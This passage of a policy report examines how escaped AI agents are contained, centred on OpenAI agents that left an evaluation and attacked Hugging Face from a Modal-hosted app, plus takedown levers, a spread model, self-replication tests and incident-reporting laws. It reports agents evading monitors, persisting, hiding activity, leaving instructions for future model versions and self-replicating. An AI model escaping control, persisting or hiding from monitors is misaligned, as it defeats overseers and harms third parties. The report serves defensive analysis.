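Staff then preserve the evidence before anyone wipes or rebuilds a machine. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend keeping agents' transcripts in write-once storage, where records can be added but not changed, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Crowell & Moring describe a proposed clause for US government contracts that would require AI suppliers to keep logs for at least 90 days after an incident involving government data. Services Australia learned of the Medicare breach after 83 days, so a 90-day period counted from the breach would have left it a week to ask for the records.

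#### Finding the other agents

Stopping the instance in the port makes little difference if the other thirty-nine share its work. The group's pace falls only from 4,000 to 3,900 actions an hour, and if the agents share a task list, another one can take over the unfinished job. If they can also start new agents, the group may grow while staff are shutting it down, as it would if staff stopped ten instances an hour and the rest started twelve.

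The developer therefore has to stop the whole group at once and freeze whatever connects its members, such as shared files, message boards and task lists. One order to Control Room covers all the models working under the same job identifier. But an agent may have started a separate job with its own identifier, or left behind a child process (a program started by another program). A process with no identifier is harder to find, and OpenAI says it constantly checks for models running outside the system.

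Complete records of what is supposed to be running make this search easier. The allied guidance recommends a registry of authorised agents that staff regularly compare with the agents actually running. This will become difficult as the number of agents grows. Crowell & Moring cite a Gartner prediction that the average Fortune 500 company will run 150,000 agents within two years.

An agent can also influence agents that start after it has stopped. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* describes six cases that OpenAI disclosed in September, including models that inserted instructions for future versions of themselves. A misbehaving model may also have produced training data for other models or graded their work, and deleting the model would leave those contributions in place. OpenAI's guidelines call for developers to be able to trace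 all such uses so that they can undo the effects.

#### Telling the victims and restarting

Although notification comes late in this sequence, the developer should begin it as soon as it knows whose systems are involved. Public reports help researchers, but the port needs a direct message much sooner, so that it can close its own accounts while the developer is still looking for copies of the agent. In September, OpenAI introduced a framework for investigating and disclosing misbehaviour by its models. The Business Times notes that OpenAI had acknowledged some incidents only after others reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a public collection of software packages.

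Before restarting, the developer has to know how the agent got out and confirm that the route is closed. OpenAI resumed its July tests after blocking the routes it knew about, and the attack on Hugging Face began four days later. In September, it also had agents search for unknown routes. It fixed the flaws they found and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, then resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. The tests found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors, which does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

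### Pauses and safety cases

OpenAI stopped or slowed its work several times in 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, it halted frontier models on its research machines wherever they could run code or use tools with possible internet access. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly and then reviewed the other projects one by one. It also suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in August. In November it said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra until the model met its safety standards.

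A company that pauses to make repairs also needs a way to decide whether the next run is safe enough. OpenAI's September guidelines propose safety cases for this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from safety-critical industries, where companies must present evidence for their safety claims.

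A training safety case at OpenAI would cover alignment (whether the model behaves as intended), containment and monitoring. It would address, for example, how staff have checked the training tasks for loopholes that reward cheating, and whether the model can tell when it is being tested. Several senior managers would review the case, and each could veto the training run.

The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so they would not have covered the July incident, which began in an evaluation. By November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job that runs a model as an agent. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. One reason is that each more capable model may behave in new ways, whereas engineers can test an aircraft part under known loads for years.

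### What outsiders have checked

Almost all of this information comes from OpenAI. According to The Straits Times, METR and Redwood Research examined some of the company's internal safeguards in a pilot review and reported in October that they had found several new weaknesses. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The table compares what OpenAI reports with what outsiders have confirmed.

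| Measure | What OpenAI reports | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs after the pilot review | It has fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards | METR and Redwood found the weaknesses but had not verified the repairs in October |
| Training without internet access | Its own agents tested the barriers, and it fixed the flaws they found | None reported |
| New monitoring system | In a replay, it raised an alert about 30 minutes after the July escape | No published independent validation |
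| Control Room | It stops a job's model output within 35 seconds | No independent results disclosed |
| Safety cases | Senior managers review them and can veto a run | None reported; the reviewers are OpenAI's own managers |

Some of these measures would be fairly easy to check. An outside evaluator could start a harmless test agent on a random day, have it do something forbidden, and time how long OpenAI takes to notice and stop it. Confirming that no other copies were running would be harder, because the evaluator would need access to records from OpenAI's entire research network.

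## How an agent is contained once it runs on other people's computers

A developer can suspend the model, cut the network connection and freeze the files on its own machines without asking anyone. Once an agent works from someone else's machines, the options for containing it depend mainly on where its model runs. If the agent still calls the developer's model, the developer can cut off its access wherever it is. If it runs on downloaded or stolen weights, someone has to get the host to switch off the machine. If it has copied itself to machines in several countries, hosts or governments in all of them have to act, and some may not respond.

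### Who can act, and on what authority

| Lever | Who holds it | Usual authority | When it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | The developer, or another company that serves the model | Terms of service | The agent calls a model on that company's machines |
| Accounts | Services that the agent logs in to, such as code or storage sites | Terms of service, or a local court order | The agent needs those accounts to work or pass messages |
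| Hosting | The owner of the machine | Customer contract, or a local court order | Somebody has identified the host, and it responds |
| Domain names | Registrars, which sell names, and registries, which run endings such as .com | Registration contracts, or court orders | Copies use a web address to find each other or fetch instructions |
| Payments | Banks, card companies and cryptocurrency exchanges | Court orders, sanctions and money-laundering law | The agent pays for its machines |

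All five levers can work against an agent that calls its developer's model, but nobody can withdraw model access from an agent that runs on its own copy of the weights. If that agent runs on hijacked machines, it has no hosting bills, so freezing its money does little to stop it. When such an agent has copies in several countries, each company can act only on the copies that use that company's machines or services.

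Most of this authority comes from contracts. A host can suspend the freight company within minutes, without a judge's approval, because the company agreed to terms that forbid break-ins. But the contract doesn't oblige the host to help the port.

Some rules push companies to act. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host that knows of illegal activity on its machines and doesn't act quickly can lose its protection from liability. Since April 2024, ICANN, which coordinates internet names, has required registrars and registries for endings such as .com to respond promptly to good evidence that someone is using a name to spread malware or run a network of hijacked computers. Countries set their own rules for national endings such as .de.

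### Agents that still call the developer's model

A developer that has found the right account can warn the operator, slow the agent down, or suspend or close the account, as Chocron and colleagues describe. Companies such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI, which serve published models to paying customers, can do the same. None of this requires the host's help, so it works even if the machine is in a country whose government won't cooperate.

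A developer can sometimes withdraw a whole model without affecting customers. The model mainly responsible for the July attack had none, and by late July OpenAI had encrypted it and blocked its own researchers from using it, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Withdrawing GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, would have cut off paying customers.

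An operator may use models from more than one company. Chocron and colleagues cite a lone attacker who broke into several Mexican government bodies using Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. If Anthropic alone had closed the attacker's account, the attacker might have continued with GPT-4.1. To prevent this, developers would have to tell each other about such accounts, and even then the operator could switch to a published model on rented machines.

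Governments have few ways to order a quick cut-off. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to request that a developer restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and to fine developers that refuse. The procedure involves hearings and deadlines, and would be far too slow to stop an agent that is already inside a port.

In July OpenAI could have cut off its agents at any time, but it didn't know about the attack. Hugging Face didn't know whom to ask, so it had to contain the agents from inside its own systems.

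### How Hugging Face stopped the July intrusion

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and it detected the intrusion by connecting several signals that were easy to miss separately. Its engineers fixed the weaknesses that had let the agents run code, removed the agents' foothold and rebuilt the compromised machines. They also replaced the affected passwords and keys, began replacing others as a precaution, and tightened the rules on what could run on the company's systems. Because the agents had spread over a weekend, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach a person within minutes on any day.

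All of these steps were necessary because the agents were persistent. Extracts from the company's later reconstruction, in skybrian's post, describe agents that switched channels when one was blocked and repeatedly returned to earlier leads. If engineers had rebuilt the machines but kept the old passwords, the agents could have logged back in.

Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the reconstruction, told Forlini that the agents had only simulated every destructive command they sent to the company's cloud systems. Hugging Face had to evict an intruder but apparently did not have to restore deleted data, which probably made recovery easier.

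Replacing the credentials also helped with attribution. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI realised its agents were responsible only when Hugging Face told it that the credentials it had found no longer worked.

It isn't certain that these measures ended the attack. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* credits Hugging Face's security team with blocking the agents' access. But METR found that many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July for unknown reasons. Hugging Face's reconstruction includes agent activity until the afternoon of 13 July, so the agents had not all stopped by themselves. The security team's blocking and the unexplained end of many runs probably both contributed.

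#### The machine in between

The agents attacked from a machine on the platform of Modal, an American cloud company. Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* explains that a customer had put an application online that ran code for anyone, without requiring a login. The agents used this application as their base. Modal says its platform was never compromised and no other customer's work was affected.

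At least three parties could therefore have closed the base: the customer, Modal, and any larger company that rented the machine to Modal. The customer could have added a login. Modal could have stopped the application, which would have affected more people. A supplier would have affected the most people, because it might have had to switch off machines that other customers were using.

Hugging Face says it recovered some of the agents' logs from this outside machine during a "counter-intervention" to stop the intrusion. Whether a victim may do this depends on who gives permission. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids entering someone else's computer without authorisation and has no exception for victims trying to stop an attack. A victim in another country could also break that country's law, so it is safer to ask the host to copy the logs.

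Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asks why prosecutors aren't charging OpenAI under the same Act, and how the attack differs from the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that escaped. One difference is that the student who wrote the worm, and was convicted, released it knowing that it would enter other people's machines, while OpenAI meant to keep its agents offline. In any case, a prosecution would come too late to help stop the agents.

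#### Whether a Chinese model helped

Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that the attack was "ultimately contained with assistance from" an open model by the Chinese developer Z.ai.

Hugging Face says its staff first tried to analyse the agents' actions with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked real attack commands because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini identifies the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face says it then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines, and the model deciphered most of the agents' encrypted commands. According to the company, the analysis showed which credentials the agents had touched and which activity was a decoy, and it took hours instead of days.

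GLM-5.2 therefore helped mainly with the investigation. A list of exposed credentials is useful for containment because engineers can use it to see what to replace, but Hugging Face doesn't credit the model with detecting or blocking the agents. Hugging Face ran the published weights on its own computers, so it needed no cooperation from Z.ai during the attack, although Xiao also presents the episode as evidence that international cooperation is important.

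The refusals exposed a problem with restricting models. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, complained that victims need strong models "within hours or even minutes", not a closed application process, according to Carrier Management (2026). Developers could address much of this complaint by approving security teams before an incident. Hugging Face advises defenders to keep a tested model ready on their own machines, which also keeps stolen passwords from reaching an outside company. The company says this advice is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

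### Agents on downloaded or stolen weights

If the freight company had run its agent on a published model, nobody could recall the weights, because thousands of other people would have copies. The port would have to ask the host in B to disconnect the machine and keep its memory and disk for investigators, as a developer would do with its own machines.

A host can't identify a dangerous agent by its model if the model's weights are published, because many honest customers run the same file. If the weights were stolen, the developer could ask hosts to look for the file's hash, since no one else should have it, but this would catch only a thief who hadn't altered the file. Hosts therefore have to rely mostly on what the agent does, such as scanning other networks.

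Containment also depends on the size of the model. A model with 700 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 700 gigabytes. It needs at least nine graphics chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes more than an hour and a half. Relatively few machines can run such a model, and a hosting company may notice the transfer. A model with nine billion parameters can run on a good home computer, where responders have no hosting company to contact.

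Some hosts ignore complaints on purpose and charge criminals extra for it. In February 2025 the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia imposed sanctions on Zservers, a Russian company that rented machines to ransomware gangs. Such a host may still keep its machines in a country whose authorities will act. Dutch police seized 127 Zservers servers in Amsterdam that same month.

#### Customer checks by cloud companies

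In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks must verify theirs. Providers would record customers' names, addresses, means of payment and internet addresses, and keep these records for two years after an account closed. Foreign resellers would have to follow the same rules. A year later the department had not finalised the proposal.

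Such checks would give the host a real person to contact when an agent misbehaves. They would also make it harder for an agent to rent machines by itself, because it has no identity documents. Both benefits disappear if the agent hijacks a machine or uses someone else's account.

Identity checks would probably have made no difference in July, because Modal's customer was genuine and had left an application open to strangers. Modal says this is never the default setting and that it offers tools to restrict access. A routine scan for applications that run strangers' code without a login would have been more useful than checking the customer's identity. Identity checks in one country may also send dishonest customers to hosts in another, although customers running the most capable models need hosts with suitable chips.

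### Copies in several countries

Police have some experience with programs that run in many countries at once. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries, including the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Ukraine, took over the servers that controlled Emotet, a large network of infected computers. German police then used the network's update system to remove the program from victims' machines that April, but Emotet was back by November.

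Seizing central servers would do less against agents that each have their own weights, because every copy can continue without instructions until someone finds and stops it. Judges in the United States can issue warrants to do this on American computers, even if the owners don't know about it. In January 2025, the Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted PlugX, malware used by Chinese hackers, from about 4,200 American computers. Such warrants give no authority over machines in other countries.

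If a foreign government doesn't respond, the remaining legal grounds for accessing computers on its territory are narrow. Under the International Law Commission's rules, a state can plead necessity only if it has no other way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, so it couldn't plead necessity over a copied price list.

Politics may slow a response even where the law is clear. Schneier thinks the July attack would have become an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. A government facing public accusations may be reluctant to admit it has anything to take down.

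#### How fast takedowns have to be

A simple model shows why a few slow countries matter so much. It is an illustration, and all its inputs are invented. Suppose each copy of an agent gains *g* new hosts a day. A share *p* of the hosts lies in places where a takedown takes *U* days, and elsewhere it takes *A* days. An average copy then runs for (1 − *p*)*A* + *pU* days and leaves this many successors:

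R = *g* × [(1 − *p*)*A* + *pU*]

If R is below 1, each copy leaves fewer than one successor on average, so the number of copies declines. Epidemiologists use the same reasoning for infections.

Suppose each copy of the agent spreads to a new host every two days on average (*g* = 0.5 per day), 20% of hosts are in places where takedowns are slow (*p* = 0.2), and takedowns elsewhere take one day (*A* = 1). If takedowns in the slow places take *U* days, each copy makes an average of R = 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.2*U*) = 0.4 + 0.1*U* new copies before it is removed. The number of copies therefore declines only if *U* is less than six days.

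| Days for a slow takedown (*U*) | Successors per copy (R) | Copies in the fifth generation, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 17 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 538 |
| 30 | 3.4 | About 45,000 |

Faster action in cooperative countries helps only up to a point, because *U* would have to be under ten days even if their takedowns were instant. Halving the rate of spread, *g*, to 0.25 helps more, raising the limit on *U* from six days to 16 if nothing else changes. Better passwords and customer checks could therefore help as much as faster police work.

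Mutual legal assistance takes about ten months (300 days) on average. If takedowns in slow jurisdictions had to wait for it, the number of copies of the agent would fall only if fewer than one host in 300 were in those jurisdictions.

The model leaves out several things that would make containment harder. Agents might choose hosts where takedowns are slow. If copies on slow hosts spread only to other slow hosts, their number shrinks only if *g* × *U* is below 1, which here means takedowns within two days. The model also assumes that someone eventually finds every copy. A copy that nobody finds can keep spreading, and weights stored on a disk can be run again months later. Takedowns may also slow down when thousands of complaints arrive at once.

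Other omissions make the model too pessimistic. It ignores that suitable machines run out, that owners fix the weakness that let the agents in, that freezing one payment account could stop many copies at once, and that a small number of copies may die out by chance. The six-day limit comes from the invented inputs, and a real response would need measurements of *g* and *p* that nobody has.

### Whether agents can keep themselves going

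*g* is above zero only if an agent can copy itself, and the main public evidence on whether agents can do this comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In April 2025 it published RepliBench, a set of tests that divides self-replication into four parts: getting money and computing power, copying model weights, starting a copy on a new machine, and keeping it running. Given ten attempts at a task, the best model tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed at least once on 15 of 20 kinds of task, and on 9 of 20 in their hardest versions. Models could rent cloud machines and write programs that spread, but they struggled to pass identity checks and keep copies running.

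AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that the best models had a success rate of about 60% on replication tests, up from about 5% in 2023. It cautioned that they were unlikely to replicate successfully under real conditions. The tests use simplified environments, and nobody tries to shut the agent down while it works.

A real agent also has to complete all the steps in sequence. If each of four steps succeeded 60% of the time, independently of the others, a whole attempt would succeed about 13% of the time. A single agent making one attempt would probably fail, but a group making a thousand attempts would succeed about 130 times.

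AISI's 60% figure is for 2025 models, and the July attack provides newer evidence from outside the laboratory. According to Hugging Face's reconstruction, OpenAI's agents repeatedly started from nothing in temporary environments, rebuilt their tools and restored their communications. Most of their 17,600 recorded actions failed, but they made so many attempts that the failures did not stop them.

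The agents still depended on OpenAI's computers for every decision. They did not have to pay for machines, and their activity fell when their runs ended. The attack therefore showed that agents can survive in hostile systems for several days as long as somebody else runs the model. It isn't evidence that they can find and keep the chips to run a large model themselves, which is probably the hardest part.

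### Measures that would affect the whole world

If ordinary takedowns fail, a government might consider more drastic measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, examines three that the United States could in theory carry out quickly and alone. It assumes an AI system that is spreading around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat, a situation far more serious than any of the 2026 incidents.

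One option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground to create electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so reaching a tenth of the Earth's land would take roughly 150 explosions. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the strength of the pulse to a tenth. Data centres might survive while the power grid failed, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

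Another option is to shut down the internet. Vermeer considers doing this by disabling the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers, nine of them based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But stored copies of the addresses would keep most websites reachable for about a day, and an agent could connect using the numerical addresses directly. Stopping the routing of traffic would require control over almost all the largest network companies, most of which are probably outside the United States.

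Cutting physical connections would be slower still. There are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private cables and satellites would remain. A shutdown would also disrupt payments, public safety and industrial control systems. The shutdown would only slow the agent, and people would have to remove it without using the internet.

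The remaining option is to release other AI programs against the agent. Some could fill up computers so that the agent has nowhere to run, while others could search for copies and delete them. Vermeer considers this more likely to work than the other options, but highly speculative. Limits that keep such a program under control might also make it too weak to defeat the agent, and without them it could become a second agent to contain. The defensive program would at least have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue agent might have to take whatever machines it could find.

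Vermeer concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable, and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on coordinating with others before a crisis. He deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, but notes that these would probably be better whenever the targets are known. In the takedown model, prior coordination would lower *U* at a tiny fraction of the cost of a global shutdown.

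Even choosing the right measure would take time. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack. They did not learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible until the second round, set about a week later. The exercise showed that identifying who or what was behind the attack was a key need for shaping the international response. If each copy of an agent gained an average of half a new host a day and nobody took any down, 100 copies would become about 1,700 in a week.

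### Abuse and mistakes

Anyone with the power to shut down machines that host rogue agents can misuse it. A government could falsely claim that a newspaper's server hosts one, and a company could make the same claim about a competitor's. Governments already cut off communications for political reasons. Access Now, a digital rights group, counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024.

Honest mistakes can do a lot of damage too. In 2014 Microsoft got an American court order to take over more than 20 domains belonging to No-IP, a company whose service criminals were using to control infected computers. No-IP said millions of legitimate addresses also stopped working. In the July case, Forlini reports that Hugging Face had to clarify that Modal itself had not been hacked. If another government had ordered Modal offline because of the first reports, many customers unconnected to the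 attack would have lost service.

As with canaries, false alarms could far outnumber correct ones. Suppose a cloud company rents out a million machines and ten of them run copies of a rogue agent. A detector that finds 90% of the copies and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other machines would produce nine correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Automatically deleting every machine it flagged would be indefensible. Briefly freezing the machines' outside connections while someone checked might be acceptable, though not for a hospital's machines.

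Roberto Baldoni, the first head of Italy's national cybersecurity agency, proposes a compromise in an article for CEPA, a policy institute that works on US-European relations. Governments would define in advance when companies may intervene. Companies could then take narrow, reversible steps on systems they control, such as revoking access or suspending an agent. Public authorities would take over if those steps were not enough. Entering computers in another country would always require government authorisation.

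This answers much of the objection for a single account or machine, since the owner can restore it after a mistake. The answer would be stronger if every freeze expired after, say, 72 hours unless a court extended it, and if the affected customer could appeal. Baldoni adds that governments need enough technical expertise to judge what companies tell them. Without it, officials would have to approve whatever a company requested, and that company might be the one whose agent escaped.

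The objection is much harder to answer for entering foreign machines or shutting down whole networks. These steps affect people who can't vote out the government that ordered them, and may be impossible to undo. Baldoni describes a new White House memorandum that lets approved American companies carry out specified surveillance against foreign criminal organisations if the government gives written permission for each operation. An honest freight company with a runaway agent isn't a criminal organisation, so the memorandum would not cover the case where the company's government and C's have most reason to cooperate.

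## Which incidents must be reported, to whom and how fast

A's government can usually warn C about the freight company's agent only if the developer or the freight company reports it first. Both have reasons not to report it, because a report can lead to an investigation, a lawsuit or bad publicity.

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) describe a problem they call detection asymmetry. A developer may notice that someone has stolen its model weights, but it can't see what the thief does with them. The authorities who later see the damage don't know about the theft. Gomez and colleagues argue that reporting should be mandatory because the companies that see the first signs have the least incentive to report them.

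### What the laws require

The table compares the main duties as of autumn 2026. A reporting threshold is the condition under which someone must or may report an incident.

| Rule | Threshold | Deadline | Recipient | Start date | Must a foreign victim or government be told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | No |
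| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | The same kinds of serious incident | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | No |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | As above | August 2025 | No |
| California's SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services; another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | 1 January 2026 | No |
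| New York's RAISE Act | The same four kinds | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | An office in the Department of Financial Services; another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | 1 January 2027 | No |
| China's cyber incident rules | Cyber incidents above set levels of damage | 1 to 4 hours | Cyberspace regulator, sector regulators or police | 1 November 2025 | No |

#### The European Union

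In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules that define high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The article on reporting incidents has formally applied since August, but no system will count as high-risk until December 2027.

The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. Normally the company reports to the authority of the member state where the incident happened. If the company developed both the system and the underlying model, it will usually report to the AI Office instead, and the AI Office must inform the member state where the company or its legal representative is based. For example, if an American developer has its representative in Ireland and its hiring system harms people in Greece, the AI Office would have to tell Ireland, but the new rule doesn't require it to tell Greece.

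The duty for general-purpose models is more relevant to agents. It covers models on the EU market that are capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risks, wherever the developer is based. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) supplies the deadlines in days that the Act leaves out. A company that has signed the Code, as OpenAI has, should report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within 15.

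The reporting deadline runs from when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. If the company doesn't know something yet, it says so in the report. It then sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Allowing an incomplete first report should remove one of OpenAI's reasons for delay in the Medicare case, which was that it wanted to understand more of the facts first.

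The Code is vague about which breaches count as serious. *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the criteria for reporting among the questions that the Code leaves open. The Code is also in some tension with the Act, whose definition of a serious incident requires harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment. If the two conflict, the Act's definition prevails, so a company could argue that a break-in that caused no such harm was not reportable.

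#### California and New York

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer must report four kinds of incident involving a "frontier model", which means one trained with more than 10^26 calculations:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" becomes real. The law defines this as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, in which a model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.
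3. The developer loses control of the model and this causes death or injury.
4. The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same four triggers but applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York State. The main difference is the deadline. The Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives developers 72 hours from when they have good reason to believe an incident has occurred, while California gives them 15 days from discovery.

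The freight company has no duty to report under either law, because both apply to developers. The developer must report, but may not know what its customer's agent did. If the agent runs on a small published model, no one has to report the incident, however much damage the agent does.

The two laws also contain little about other countries. California's officials may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government. New York's office may pass them to "other governmental entities". The Act doesn't define this term, so it could perhaps include a foreign agency, but the office doesn't have to tell one. In both states, the 24-hour report goes to the authority appropriate to the incident. If an American AI agent were about to cause a fatal accident in Australia, that could arguably be an Australian authority, though a company's lawyers might well disagree.

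California and New York exempt these incident reports from their public-records laws, so a foreign government can't learn of an incident by requesting the report. California will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027, and New York from 2028.

#### China

China's deadlines are much shorter, but its rules are mainly for organisations whose own networks suffer the damage. Since November 2025, organisations that run networks in China have had to report major cyber incidents within four hours, or within one hour if they run critical infrastructure. Major incidents include leaks of personal data on more than a million people and direct losses of more than five million yuan. A Chinese developer whose agent broke into a foreign port would probably have no duty to report it unless the developer's own systems were also affected. China's national emergency plan, revised in 2025, includes AI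 among the risks that officials should prepare for, but the plan is for government bodies and sets no deadline for AI developers.

### A test of reporting thresholds

Gomez and colleagues designed eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. They class an incident as "escalate" if countries need to coordinate, "alert" if countries should share information or offer help, and "discard" if no international response is needed. The table applies the criteria to the freight agent, which Gomez and colleagues did not consider.

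| Criterion | Question | Probable answer for the freight agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI causation | Did AI help cause the incident? | Yes, but the port may not know this at first |
| 2. Scope | Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military use? | No |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did AI assist with a weapon of mass destruction, did weights leave the developer, or did the developer lose control? | No, if the developer can still close the account |
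| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? | Yes, if other instances have entered other ports |
| 5. Harm | Is there a recognised kind of harm, and is it severe or catastrophic? | There is harm, but it isn't severe |
| 6. Spread | Does containment require international coordination? | Yes |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | Possibly, since nobody can take back copied records |
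| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that others share? | Yes, if other ports have similar systems |

The result would probably be an alert, because the incident crosses borders but the harm isn't severe. A's government would then share what it knew with C. None of the laws in the first table requires this.

#### Ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues then applied the criteria to ten incidents and varied the details to see when the result would change.

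| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | Espionage by a Chinese-linked group using Claude Code; sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm among chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; a Russian-linked network that planted false news in AI training data |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer |
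| Discard (3) | An alleged plot to use the poison ricin; military targeting systems in Israel; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The criteria worked best for incidents with a clear beginning, a clear role for AI and serious harm, such as the espionage campaign. The coding agent is closer to the freight case. After a maintainer rejected a change the agent had proposed, the agent researched him and criticised him in public. Nobody identified its operator or model, but the framework still produced an alert, so it can do so without a completed trace.

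It does depend on knowing that AI was involved. Gomez and colleagues discarded the ricin case partly because nobody had confirmed that AI played a role. The port couldn't confirm it in the first hours either, when its engineers would see only an intruder. The framework allows for degrees of confidence at this step, and C's government would need to accept fairly low confidence, because a warning would be less useful by the time it was certain.

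#### Triggers that need no confirmed harm

An incident that meets criterion 3 goes straight to escalation, even if nobody has been hurt. Gomez and colleagues argue that this is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the risk and its results. A theft of model weights fits these conditions well. Under the first of California's triggers, the developer would have to wait for a death or injury before reporting the theft, and it might never be able to connect the two.

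Gomez and colleagues found only one reporting trigger in the EU and Californian laws that doesn't require confirmed harm, the Californian rule on deceptive models. New York now has the same trigger. This finding may be a little too harsh on the EU, because the Code lists theft of model weights as a serious cybersecurity breach with its own five-day deadline. But the Code is voluntary, and it isn't clear that the Act's definition supports that deadline.

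A broad reading of criterion 3 could have produced a warning before the attack on Hugging Face. On 5 July, OpenAI staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of an internal server. If this counts as a loss of control, it would have justified escalation six days before the attack. But OpenAI took the server offline and could reasonably have said it had regained control.

#### Grouping and near misses

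Criterion 4 treats small incidents as one large incident if they share a root cause. This matters for agents because forty instances of an agent can each do a small amount of damage in a different country, and a government that saw only its own case might not consider it worth reporting. Gomez and colleagues took the idea from the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures in finance and requires banks to add up related incidents.

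The AI laws don't do this. California's definition of catastrophic risk refers to "a single incident". The Code lets a company combine similar incidents in one report, but each must already be serious, so this reduces paperwork without getting smaller incidents reported. Grouping smaller incidents would also require someone to see cases from several developers together, and no one currently does.

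Criterion 8, the near-miss rule, triggers an alert when someone narrowly avoids an incident and discovers a weakness that others may share. In the Moltbook case, researchers got into the exposed database in under three minutes and found about 1.5 million access tokens. The harm was modest, but a criminal who got there first could have taken over many agents. According to Gomez and colleagues, no binding AI law requires companies to report near misses. The Code calls for near-miss data only in reports on serious incidents that have occurred.

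#### How far to trust the test

Gomez and colleagues tested their own framework. They chose the criteria, incidents and variations, and judged whether each answer was right. Ten cases are too few to estimate how often the framework would miss something important. The paper acknowledges that other assessors might have answered some questions differently, and it recommends exercises with outside participants.

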